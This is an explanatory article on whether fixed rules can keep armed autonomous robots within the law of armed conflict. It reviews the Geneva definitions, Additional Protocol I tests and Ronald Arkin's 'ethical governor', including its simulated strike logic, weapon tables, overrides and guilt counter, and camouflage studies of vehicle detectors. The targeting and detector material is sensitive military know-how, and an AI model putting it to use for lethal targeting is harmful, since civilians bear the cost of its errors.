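# Constraining armed autonomous robots with fixed rules and the law of armed conflict

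## Armed autonomous robots and the law that applies to them

A sentry gun is a fixed weapon with sensors and a powered mount that guards a stretch of ground. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on military AI, describes a version that, once a commander switches it on, picks out moving objects inside a set area and fires at them without anyone approving the individual shots. Its installers therefore have to settle most questions about its fire in advance, including which ground it covers and for how long, what sort of object counts as a target, and what should make it hold fire. The legal question is whether rules written beforehand can keep the gun's attacks lawful.

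The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), consists of treaties and custom that govern conduct in war, and it applies to new weapons as well as old ones. States have argued for more than a decade about whether autonomous weapons need further rules, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, *A/RES/80/57*, reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL. The dispute is over which weapons can comply, and under what conditions. Gordon Johnson of the US Joint Forces Command argued in 2005 that robots would do better than soldiers because they feel no fear and do not forget orders. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the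 UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments that the law requires.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. Identifying means matching sensor data to a kind of object, such as a tank or a person. Selecting means choosing one such object to attack, and engaging means using force against it. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* recounts that the US Department of Defense adopted a similar definition in a 2012 directive, which covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The definition includes simple technology, such as a weapon that fires whenever its sensor picks up a certain radar signal, as well as weapons that run neural networks.

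With an autonomous weapon, the user knows less about the strike. In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the advocacy group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article on weapon reviews, says the key feature is that, after the human decision, sensor processing determines the exact object, time and place of the strike. The commander of the sentry gun knows the strip of ground and the hours of operation, but not who or what will cross it.

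A remotely operated armed drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot picks the target and releases the missile, no matter how far away the pilot is or how much of the flying the drone does by itself. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. It sifts images or intercepted signals for possible targets, and people then decide whether to attack and with what. Under time pressure, those people may accept the software's suggestions with little checking, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Their approval may then be a weak safeguard, but they still make the decision to attack.

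Writers on the subject often sort weapons by whether a human is "in the loop" (the weapon does nothing without human action), "on the loop" (a human supervises and can step in) or "out of the loop". *Warfare* treats the difference between the last two as a matter of degree. A commander can switch off a sentry gun, but if the gun fires faster than a person can react, it is not supervised in any useful sense. The entry makes the same point about Phalanx, the US Navy's gun for shooting down incoming missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome.

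The states in the CCW now have their own description of autonomous weapons, in paragraph 25 of the final report of their Group of Governmental Experts. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes it as non-binding. Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) quotes an earlier draft by the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. That draft covered a combination of weapons and linked technical components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Delegates reworked the paragraph until the last day. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, gives the agreed description as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target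 with force, without human intervention.

Before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description. The description therefore covers a system based on what it can do, regardless of its main function or the purpose for which engineers designed it. The group had considered and rejected proposals to include those criteria. A maker therefore cannot exclude a weapon by calling it a defensive system or a surveillance platform. The word "lethal" in the official term, "lethal autonomous weapon system", also does little to narrow the description. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, already provided that a system stays within the description even if people can use it merely to injure or to destroy objects.

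The chair's second point was about paragraph 25's exclusion of weapons that engage a "specific group of targets". He explained that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. The description still covers a weapon if the system itself selects which objects to attack within a category. On the chair's reading, if an officer sees four tanks at a crossroads and launches missiles that home in on those four, the missiles are excluded. The description does cover a munition that the officer sends to circle over a valley for two hours and strike any vehicle with the radar outline of a tank, even though the officer chose the outline.

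Several delegations distrusted this exclusion. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 31 August, Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets" because that word order would make clear that a human had determined each target in the group. The chair deliberately kept his own order. Ireland warned of a loophole, because the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Ten minutes later, the tanks at the crossroads may have left and an ambulance may be there instead. This objection applies to the law as well as the definition, because the legal tests depend on circumstances that change in the same way.

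### The legal tests

Most of the tests are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers international armed conflicts. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence, so the sentry gun carries out attacks even if it only guards a fence. The definition does not settle how to count attacks. If the gun fires at six people over one night, a lawyer could treat the night as six attacks or as a single attack that the commander decided on at dusk. The count matters because the duties below apply to each attack, and at dusk the commander can weigh six separate shootings only as far as he or she can foresee them.

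The principle of **distinction** in Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities" and prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school is normally a civilian object, but it can become a military objective when troops start firing from its windows, and lose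 that status when they leave. A gun that fires at anything that moves does not make these distinctions itself, so its use could comply with these rules only where people had made sure that no civilians or civilian objects would enter its area.

**Persons hors de combat.** The French phrase means "out of the fight". Article 41 prohibits attacks on anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unable to defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The protection applies if the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, that the person is in one of these conditions. A soldier can go from being a lawful target to being protected in a second or two, without changing uniform or moving.

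**Proportionality.** An attack on a military objective may be lawful even if it kills civilians, but Article 51(5)(b) requires that the expected loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are judged by what was expected before the attack. An attack does not break this rule merely because it kills more civilians than anyone could reasonably have expected, and a reckless attack may break it even if nobody is killed.

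**Precautions in attack.** Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable given the circumstances, including military considerations. The duty to cancel is hard to meet with an autonomous weapon because the duty continues after launch. If no person is watching, new information has to reach the machine or someone who can stop it.

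**Weapon review.** Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not. Customary law, meaning general practice that states accept as law, still binds them. In its 2005 study of customary humanitarian law, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded that distinction, proportionality, the main precautions and the protection of persons hors de combat are customary rules in both civil wars and wars between states. The United States has criticised the study's methods but accepts distinction and proportionality as binding. Lawyers disagree about whether custom requires states to review new weapons, but the United States does so under its own policy.

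States agree on the core but not on all the wording. On the last day of the Geneva talks, Türkiye stated for the record that it accepted the report's "must" sentences as a technical reference, and that this was not an admission that they reflect settled customary law.

These duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals. The December 2025 draft from Geneva stated this and added that IHL imposes no obligations on machines. The United Kingdom made the same point in the morning session of 31 August, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026): "It is not the system that exercises legal agency, it is the human." According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted report affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement. A sentry gun therefore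 cannot itself violate the law of war, any more than a rifle can. If it shoots a wounded soldier, the legal questions are what the people who designed, approved, placed and activated it knew about the gun and the ground, and what they could feasibly have done. Code that stops the gun from firing is one way for those people to meet their obligations, and its legal value depends on whether they had good reason to rely on it.

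### Rules and standards

Traffic law uses both rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule. The lawmaker decides in advance what is allowed, and a driver or roadside camera only has to compare the car's speed with that limit. "Drive reasonably" is a standard. The driver has to judge what fog, ice or a nearby school requires, and a court may later disagree. The speed limit prevents a careful driver from going faster on an empty road, yet it permits 49 in thick fog. The standard fits both cases better, but drivers have less warning of what it requires, and much depends on the judgement of whoever applies it.

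IHL contains both rules and standards. The CCW protocol on blinding lasers is a rule that bans a particular type of weapon and leaves little to weigh on the battlefield. Most of the tests above are standards or contain them, such as "excessive", "feasible", "definite military advantage" and "direct part in hostilities". Even distinction combines the two, because the ban on attacking civilians allows no trade-off, but deciding whether a man carrying a box towards a mortar has lost his protection can take judgement.

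A machine cannot measure whether harm is "excessive" the way it measures temperature. Engineers can instead give it a rule it can check, such as holding fire if its sensors detect more than a certain number of people within a certain distance of the target. The rule does not have to match the legal standard exactly, but every attack it permits must be lawful in the circumstances. A cautious rule may block many lawful attacks and so deprive the commander of military advantage, but blocking them does not break the law.

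*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the principle of distinction limits when, where and how forces may deploy autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

A gun that never fires satisfies the condition, so the difficulty is finding a rule that is strict enough to stay inside L but still useful. L also changes with the circumstances. Harm to two bystanders might be proportionate in an attack on a missile launcher about to fire at a city but excessive in an attack on a single lookout, so a fixed limit that is safe for the first attack may be too permissive for the second. Restraint alone does not satisfy all of Article 57, because for each attack that goes ahead, people must still have done what was feasible to verify the target and choose the less harmful means.

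### Where a fixed rule can sit

A fixed rule here is a condition that people set before a mission to permit, forbid or stop an action, and that the machine cannot change. The last requirement matters because some systems can keep learning while they operate. Under the December 2025 draft, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.

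Such a rule can be built into the decision software, which checks a proposed shot against a list of conditions and blocks it if any condition fails. The best-known design of this kind is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor." On the sentry gun, a software rule might forbid firing at anyone with raised hands. Programmers can make the rule as detailed as they like, but it works only as well as the sensors and the software that interprets their data, so it won't protect someone whose raised hands the gun fails to detect.

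Physical mechanisms can enforce a rule without such recognition. A metal stop can keep the barrel from swinging towards a village, and a timer can destroy or disable a munition that has found no target. The draft listed self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation, along with the ability to switch a system off in time. These devices are crude. A timer set for thirty minutes, for example, limits how long the munition is dangerous but does not affect what it strikes during that time.

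People can also apply the rule by limiting the weapon's targets, area, duration of use or number of attacks. The draft named all of these limits, and suggested keeping the weapon within a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects. A commander might order that the sentry gun operate only inside a fenced strip, from midnight to five, after a patrol has checked that the strip is empty. It then matters less whether the gun can tell a soldier from a farmer, because people have taken steps to keep farmers out. This protects farmers only while the fence holds and the patrol's information is correct, and a wounded soldier inside the strip is still in danger.

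## The ethical governor, a program that can veto fire

The most famous rules for robots are Isaac Asimov's. His First Law, from a 1942 short story, forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. His robots must also obey orders and protect themselves, but only where the First Law allows it. Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) contrasted Asimov's laws with the growing use of military drones, and presented Ronald Arkin's work as an attempt to program ethical behaviour into machines that fight people.

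A sentry gun that obeyed the First Law could never fire at anyone. The clause about inaction would also require it to stop soldiers on its own side from shooting the enemy. The First Law also protects everybody equally, which IHL does not. In their 2009 article "Beyond Asimov", the roboticist Robin Murphy and the engineer David Woods called the First Law out of date, since armed forces were already putting weapons on robots. They proposed replacing it with a rule that nobody may deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Like IHL, their rule puts the duty on people, but it does not specify what the software should do when a target appears.

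Arkin worked on the software at the Georgia Institute of Technology, in a three-year project that the US Army Research Office funded from 2006. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that limits a robot's actions. The limits come from the laws of war and from rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force.

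### Removing unlawful actions from the robot's options

Let P be the set of everything a robot could do in a given situation. Most of P is harmless, such as turning, climbing or taking a photograph. Some of it is lethal, and some of the lethal actions would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. If "Unethical" stands for those forbidden lethal actions, the robot may do whatever remains:

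Permissible = P − Unethical

Arkin's design removes only the forbidden lethal actions from P, whereas Asimov's First Law would remove all of them. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin defined an ethical robot as one that complies with human ethical and social norms, in some cases those of international law. "Ethical" has a narrower meaning for the governor, whose norms are the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

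Nobody can list every forbidden action in advance, so the designers describe them with constraints, which are conditions that the software checks against the current situation. A forbidding constraint rules out a lethal action, and can come from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement. An obligating constraint comes only from the rules of engagement, and states which targets the mission requires the robot to attack. The robot has permission to fire only under this condition:

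Permission to fire ⇔ (every forbidding constraint is false) AND (at least one obligating constraint is true)

A single applicable prohibition blocks the shot, however many obligations favour firing. If neither a prohibition nor an obligation applies, the robot holds fire, so a gap in the rules leads to inaction. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, insist on an obligation to fire because they think the mere absence of a prohibition is too weak a ground for killing. In practice the obligations work as a list of approved targets. People must set the kill zones and the classes of target before the mission, and the system must confirm both before it fires. The obligation is a military one, since IHL never requires anyone to attack.

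The governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) call it largely a "bolt-on component" and compare it to James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. The practical advantage of this placement is that every lethal command has to pass the same check, even if the rest of the robot is complicated or changes between versions.

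### A legal rule in logical form

Each constraint is a record with fields for whether it forbids or obliges, which law or order it comes from, whether it is active on the current mission, and what it means in plain language. Another field holds a logical expression, which is the only part the program evaluates. Constraints from the laws of war stay in a long-term store, and changing that store requires permission from two authorised people. Constraints for a particular mission go into a short-term store.

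One prohibition in the prototype concerns cultural property. Its plain-language field explains that the laws of war prohibit attacks on such property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. Its logical form is:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means that the system has identified the target with enough confidence. If both statements are true, the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the shot.

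The law protects the building, but the logical expression that encodes it tests whether the target is near the building. Enemy fighters do not gain legal protection merely by standing beside a museum, and an attack that left the museum unharmed could be lawful. The programmers' rule therefore errs on the side of caution by blocking some lawful attacks. To apply it, somebody must choose what distance counts as "proximity", and the program needs a map that shows the museum.

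The first half of the expression also makes the rule depend on an earlier test. If the system has not identified the target, "TargetDiscriminated" is false, so the whole prohibition is false and blocks nothing. The design remains safe in that case only because the earlier test stops the robot from firing at unidentified targets. If someone reused the rule without that test, it would not stop the robot from firing at them.

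One module of the governor turns data from the sensors, the mission plan and outside intelligence into true-or-false statements such as "target within kill zone" or "target near a medical facility". It writes these to a shared store called a blackboard, and recomputes them each time the robot proposes an action. A logic interpreter then uses the statements to evaluate the active constraints.

### One proposed strike, step by step

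Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for planning robot missions. In one test, an uncrewed aircraft flew a set route with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, which weigh 500 pounds each. Its active prohibitions included attacks outside the mission boundaries, attacks on cultural property and attacks on hospitals. Inside a kill zone it came across an enemy convoy, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The group had set the aircraft's ordinary control software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to check. The proposal then went through these steps:

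1. The governor confirms that people have authorised lethal force, that military necessity exists and that someone has accepted responsibility for the mission.
2. It compares the certainty of the identification with a threshold that people set beforehand. The convoy passes. Had it fallen short, the aircraft could have manoeuvred for a better view but could not have fired.
3. It evaluates the prohibitions. The convoy is inside the kill zone and is not itself a protected object, so every prohibition is false.
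4. It evaluates the obligations. "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is true.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the convoy without breaking a prohibition or causing too much civilian harm.
6. A final gate, the "lethality permitter", passes the command to the weapons. If an earlier check had failed, the gate would have suppressed the attack, and the governor would have reported the reason to the planning software and the operator.

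A separate branch covers people who are out of the fight. If a previously identified target has since surrendered or been wounded, the program withholds fire and notifies friendly forces to take the person prisoner.

The search in step 5 uses a table of weapon characteristics. The group made up the figures for the demonstration:

| Weapon | Effectiveness against a small convoy | Radius of harm to non-combatants | Radius of structural damage |
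|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The program starts with the most effective weapon. For every release position that would destroy the target, it checks the prohibitions again, because a bomb aimed at a lawful target may still hit a hospital. It then estimates the "carnage", meaning casualties and damage to buildings, and keeps the position with the lowest figure. A second table sets how much collateral damage is acceptable at five levels of military necessity. The lowest level allows none, the second allows a "low" amount, and the highest allows even "high" damage. If the damage from the best position exceeds the limit, the program moves on to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon passes, it does not fire.

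The convoy was at the second level. The program rejected positions that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and found one that spared both. It then released the GBU-12 in an attack that might kill the people in the taxi.

This search minimises civilian harm across release positions for one weapon, but not across weapons. It stops at the first weapon whose best position is acceptable, so it never tests whether a Hellfire would have spared the taxi. The duty to take feasible precautions covers the choice of weapon, and here the programmers settled what was feasible when they set the order of the search. A commander might still reasonably prefer the bomb, since the table gives the missile only a 20% chance of success. The test for the apartment building also used the radius of structural damage, although the table puts non-combatants at risk four times further out. Such choices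 can decide who dies, and they are easy to miss when the program is summarised as minimising casualties. Whether any table could replace the legal test of proportionality is a larger dispute.

In another test, the same kind of aircraft found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery within a kill zone. The designers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition on targets near landmarks applied. The governor suppressed the attack and reported which constraint had blocked it. Its decision matched the one the US military made in the 2006 event on which the test was based, when it declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

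In both tests, the program received statements that were assumed to be correct, such as "target is a muster" (a gathering of troops), and reasoned correctly from them. It did not have to work out from a camera image whether the people at the graveside were fighters or mourners. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they believe that machines will eventually do it better than people. The simulations are good evidence that a computer can apply written constraints quickly and consistently, but they did not measure how often the inputs would be wrong.

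### Overrides, guilt and the acceptance of responsibility

The governor can block an attack that a commander wants, but Arkin and colleagues describe an override that can reverse its setting in either direction. An operator can immediately cancel permission to fire, as with an emergency stop. To fire despite the governor's veto, two authorised people must send separate coded messages. The operator first has to read an explanation of each prohibition at stake and tick it off, and the system reports the override to higher authorities. Once the veto is overridden, the designers class the machine as an extension of the soldier, who takes full responsibility for what it does.

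The designers took the case for allowing an override from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that leaders may break the rules of war only in the face of imminent catastrophe. IHL contains no such general exception, so a second key would not make an unlawful attack lawful. A more ordinary reason for an override is that the coded rules are stricter than the law in places, so an officer may need to permit a lawful attack that the program has blocked. But the same two keys would also release an unlawful one. The designers recommend against overriding a prohibition and suggest that it may be wise to leave the function out.

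The override can also cause an attack that the operator meant to stop. The designers combine it with the governor's setting using an "exclusive or", so an active override always reverses the governor's decision. Suppose an operator activates it to stop an attack, and the governor then withdraws its own permission, perhaps because a bus has entered the area. The override, if still active, would turn "do not fire" into "fire". Engineers could prevent this with two separate controls, one that can only stop the weapon and one that can only release it.

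The governor is one of four components in Arkin's full design. Park's *Ronald C. Arkin*, a summary of Arkin's 2009 book, contrasts it with "ethical behavioural control", which applies constraints earlier, when the robot generates its possible actions. With both in place, the robot should rarely propose a forbidden attack, and the governor should veto the few it does propose.

After an attack, the **ethical adaptor** compares the actual civilian harm with the governor's estimate. If the harm is worse than expected, it adds to a number that the designers call guilt, though they say the robot feels nothing. As the number rises, the adaptor disables weapons, starting with the most destructive. At a set maximum it disables them all, and the robot can then do only unarmed work such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed what happened. The number cannot fall during a mission unless an operator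 intervenes.

In the adaptor's test, a simulated helicopter bombed an enemy unit after the program predicted no civilian harm. The bomb killed two non-combatants and badly damaged a building. The designers had arbitrarily set the weights for this test at 1 point for each dead non-combatant, 50 for underestimating the deaths and 25 for underestimating the damage. The total was 77 points, which a scaling factor of 0.75 for a mission of medium importance reduced to about 58. A score of 100 disables every weapon. Errors in the forecast accounted for 75 of the 77 points. If the program had predicted the two deaths and the rules had allowed them, they would have added only 2 points before scaling. The adaptor is therefore mainly a safeguard against faulty damage estimates. It can limit further harm during a mission only after people have died, and only if a person or system counts the deaths correctly.

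The **responsibility advisor** works before the mission. The operator logs in, chooses a mission that a commander has already approved, and reads each obligation in plain language, with related cases from the news. The screen then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator types their name to accept responsibility. Arkin and colleagues tested the program on two missions, and it displayed the relevant rules in both. One was the cemetery case, and the other followed video footage of an Apache helicopter crew who fired on three people planting a bomb, killed two of them, and were then told to kill the third, who was wounded. An experimenter played the user, so the test did not show whether real operators would behave differently after reading the rules. The group left that question for later experiments. A typed name also does not settle whether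 it is fair to blame the person who typed it, which is the question behind the alleged responsibility gap.

This design fits the definition of a fixed rule fairly well. The robot cannot rewrite its constraints during a mission, and Arkin's group advised against machine learning in the ethical components, except for changes that people can inspect between missions. People can read the constraints in a way that they cannot read a neural network. But if a neural network supplies a rule with the statement "target is an enemy convoy", nobody can check that input in the same way.

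### Whether such machines could behave better than soldiers

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot could behave more ethically in war than human soldiers, though he does not claim it could be perfectly ethical, and that this improvement would be enough to save civilian lives. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait when a soldier would feel compelled to shoot first. It does not become angry or afraid. It could combine data from many sensors faster than a person can, and it could record and report violations by the soldiers around it. Arkin also mentions "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. He cites it as a likely factor in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

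His evidence of soldiers' failings comes mainly from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and Marines who served in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, which the survey defined as unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% overall thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. High levels of anger roughly doubled the rate of mistreatment.

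These figures support part of the argument, because anger predicts abuse and a machine has no anger. But most of the survey's questions concern attitudes, and the soldiers mostly admitted to kinds of mistreatment that a sentry gun could not commit. The survey did not measure how often soldiers mistake a civilian for a fighter, which is the error that matters most for a machine that selects targets. Arkin also cites a Second World War study in which only 15% of the men had fired at the enemy, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned whether S.L.A. Marshall, who wrote the study, ever collected the data. Even if he did, it is odd to list reluctance to shoot as an ethical failing, because it also protects people who should not be shot.

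The main objection is that Arkin compares real soldiers with a hypothetical robot. He uses survey data on the soldiers' worst behaviour, but describes the robot by the properties that engineers hope to give it, leaving out the faults a real machine would show in dust, under jamming or against an enemy who had learned its rules. A fair test would use a working machine and count its errors under the same conditions. It would also include a human operator with the same sensors and the same governor. The design allows the governor to veto a shot that a person has chosen, and Arkin and colleagues suggest that the responsibility advisor could also serve remotely operated robots. To the extent that the benefit comes from the veto, an armed force could have it without letting the machine choose targets.

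Arkin replies that he is proposing a hypothesis and a research programme. He writes that it is too early to tell whether the venture will succeed, and lists reliable target identification and the translation of the law into usable code among the "daunting problems remaining". He also puts the burden of proof on those who would accept present human conduct as good enough, since soldiers regularly break the law even after training. In 2013 he supported a moratorium on the use of such weapons until they met international standards, but opposed a ban. His position is consistent, but his comparison so far justifies only research on these machines, not their deployment.

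Arkin's explanations for war crimes also include some that lie with commanders rather than individual soldiers, such as unclear orders, pressure from above for a high body count, and the deliberate killing of civilians as a strategy. A robot that felt no hatred would still carry out the plans of a commander who did. The governor would restrain that commander only if he could not change its constraints, but Arkin's design lets two officers change them together.

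It is also unclear whether "better than a soldier" is the right standard. In the opinion survey, the other half of the Army project, 66% of participants wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with much computer experience, so the percentages are a poor guide to public opinion. Arkin describes the group as generally favourable to technology and robots, which makes its demand for a higher standard more notable.

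### Later work on encoding and checking the rules

The Army project ended with a prototype and no plan to field it. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Department of Defense would use the system. Lawyers were interested but doubtful. In comments that accompany Park's summary, the human rights lawyer Philip Alston said that reducing the laws of war to programmable formulae was far more problematic than Arkin's work suggests. Sarah Knuckey, another human rights lawyer, pointed to a decade of heated debate over the meaning of terms such as "direct participation in hostilities". A programmer has to choose one reading of a disputed term before the lawyers have agreed on it. Different states would presumably choose different readings, and their weapons would hold fire in different cases.

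Later research at Georgia Tech examined situations in which an attack is legal but a soldier might still decide against it, for reasons of honour or because of its effect on the local population. Constraints based only on the laws of war would not prevent such attacks, although a commander could rule out some of them through the rules of engagement.

Other researchers have tried to prove that software follows its rules. This is feasible for a governor of Arkin's type because its constraints are combinations of true-or-false statements. Twenty such statements have about a million possible combinations, and a computer can check every one to confirm that the program never grants permission to fire while a prohibition is true. In 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues similarly used model checking, a method that examines every state a program can reach, to verify that software for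 a civilian aircraft chose the least unethical plan available. Such a proof cannot show that the software's information is correct, for example that a building marked as empty really is empty.

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have moved the check from the moment of firing to the mission plan. They write the plan in a command language that can be converted into working code for different vehicles. They also translate it into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of terms and the relations between them, and run queries to prove that the plan satisfies stated ethical constraints. Simulation, testing and certification follow. The check could confirm, for example, that every attack in the plan follows an identification step and takes place inside an approved area. Commanders could then fix a faulty plan before launch. The method helps less once the situation departs from the plan, which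 is when a governor on board would have to act.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, returned to the subject in 2024 with ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), a programme named after the novelist. DARPA pays teams from companies such as Lockheed Martin and RTX, and from the University of New South Wales, to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons or a new governor. The teams are to generate many variations of a scenario and gradually raise the difficulty. Arkin's group had shown that its program gave the intended answer in a few situations that the group had designed. A benchmark with thousands of variations could show where a system begins to fail, provided that people can agree on the right answer in each one. That may be easy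 enough in the cemetery case, but two competent military lawyers could well disagree about the taxi beside the convoy.

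## Telling combatants from civilians by rule

Arkin's governor receives statements such as "target is an enemy convoy" from other software. A machine can't follow an instruction to attack only lawful targets until someone replaces "lawful target" with conditions it can check using its sensors, clock, map and stored data. How far this is possible depends mainly on what the target is.

### Warships, bridges and lorries

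Some objects are military by nature and have a distinctive appearance, sound or signal. Robert Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) lists submarines, warships, fighter aircraft and radar installations as comparatively easy to recognise. Every ship has its own acoustic profile, and an air-defence radar can be detected whenever it transmits. For such objects, engineers can write a target profile, the sensor pattern that a weapon treats as a target. The profile might require a signal that is on a given list and comes from inside a given area, both of which a machine can measure.

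In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey (2012) describes Israel's Harpy as a munition that circles until it detects a radar signal, looks the signal up in a database, and dives on the radar if it is not friendly. He objects that the Harpy cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. An enemy air-defence radar is a military objective in either place, so the danger to the children in the school is mainly a matter of proportionality and precautions rather than distinction. A radar profile contains no information about them. Distinction fails if civilian equipment transmits a similar signal. It can also fail if an object's status changes while its profile stays the same. For example, a navy may turn a warship into a hospital ship, and Sparrow suggests that such a ship should broadcast a signal to announce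 the change.

A bridge can become a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, and it looks the same from the air whether an armoured brigade or only farmers will cross it at dawn. The facts that decide its status are in the enemy's plans and the attacker's intelligence reports. A force can still use a fixed rule here if people do the legal reasoning and give the machine the result, such as coordinates that expire at six in the morning. The machine then checks only position and time. But a weapon that strikes a bridge that people have chosen is hardly selecting a target, so it may not count as autonomous.

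The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, its 2009 guidance on when civilians lose their protection, treats a lorry carrying ammunition as a military objective. A civilian who drives it from a factory to a port remains protected from direct attack, so an attacker must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm. A civilian who delivers the ammunition to an active firing position at the front almost certainly loses that protection. To apply this distinction, a machine would need to identify the load, the destination and the driver. A camera may recognise a military model of lorry, but a civilian lorry full of shells looks much like one full of food.

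### How well machines recognise vehicles

Even a good target profile works only if the sensor data match it, and an enemy has good reason to prevent that. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) studied how camouflage affects software that finds and labels military vehicles. The ordinary training set had 360 photographs of 15 types of vehicle, none of them camouflaged. The test set had 303 photographs of seven of those types under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from infrared and other sensors as well as from the eye. Detectors trained only on uncamouflaged vehicles did substantially worse on these photographs.

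The group then used image-generating software to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs. The detector's score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses vehicles, mislabels them or raises false alarms. The added camouflage raised the score by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, but by only 4.4 for multi-spectral camouflage, even after the group had trained the image generator on real examples.

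The gains suggest how much a few branches can lower the accuracy of a detector trained without them. The test conditions were also fairly easy, because most of the photographs were ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle remained clearly visible. The detector had most trouble telling similar vehicles apart. Confusing two types of enemy tank has no legal consequence if both are lawful targets, and missing a tank only means that it isn't attacked. The dangerous error for civilians is labelling a tractor as a tank. All 15 vehicle types in the study were military, so the detector's score is weak evidence of how often that would happen.

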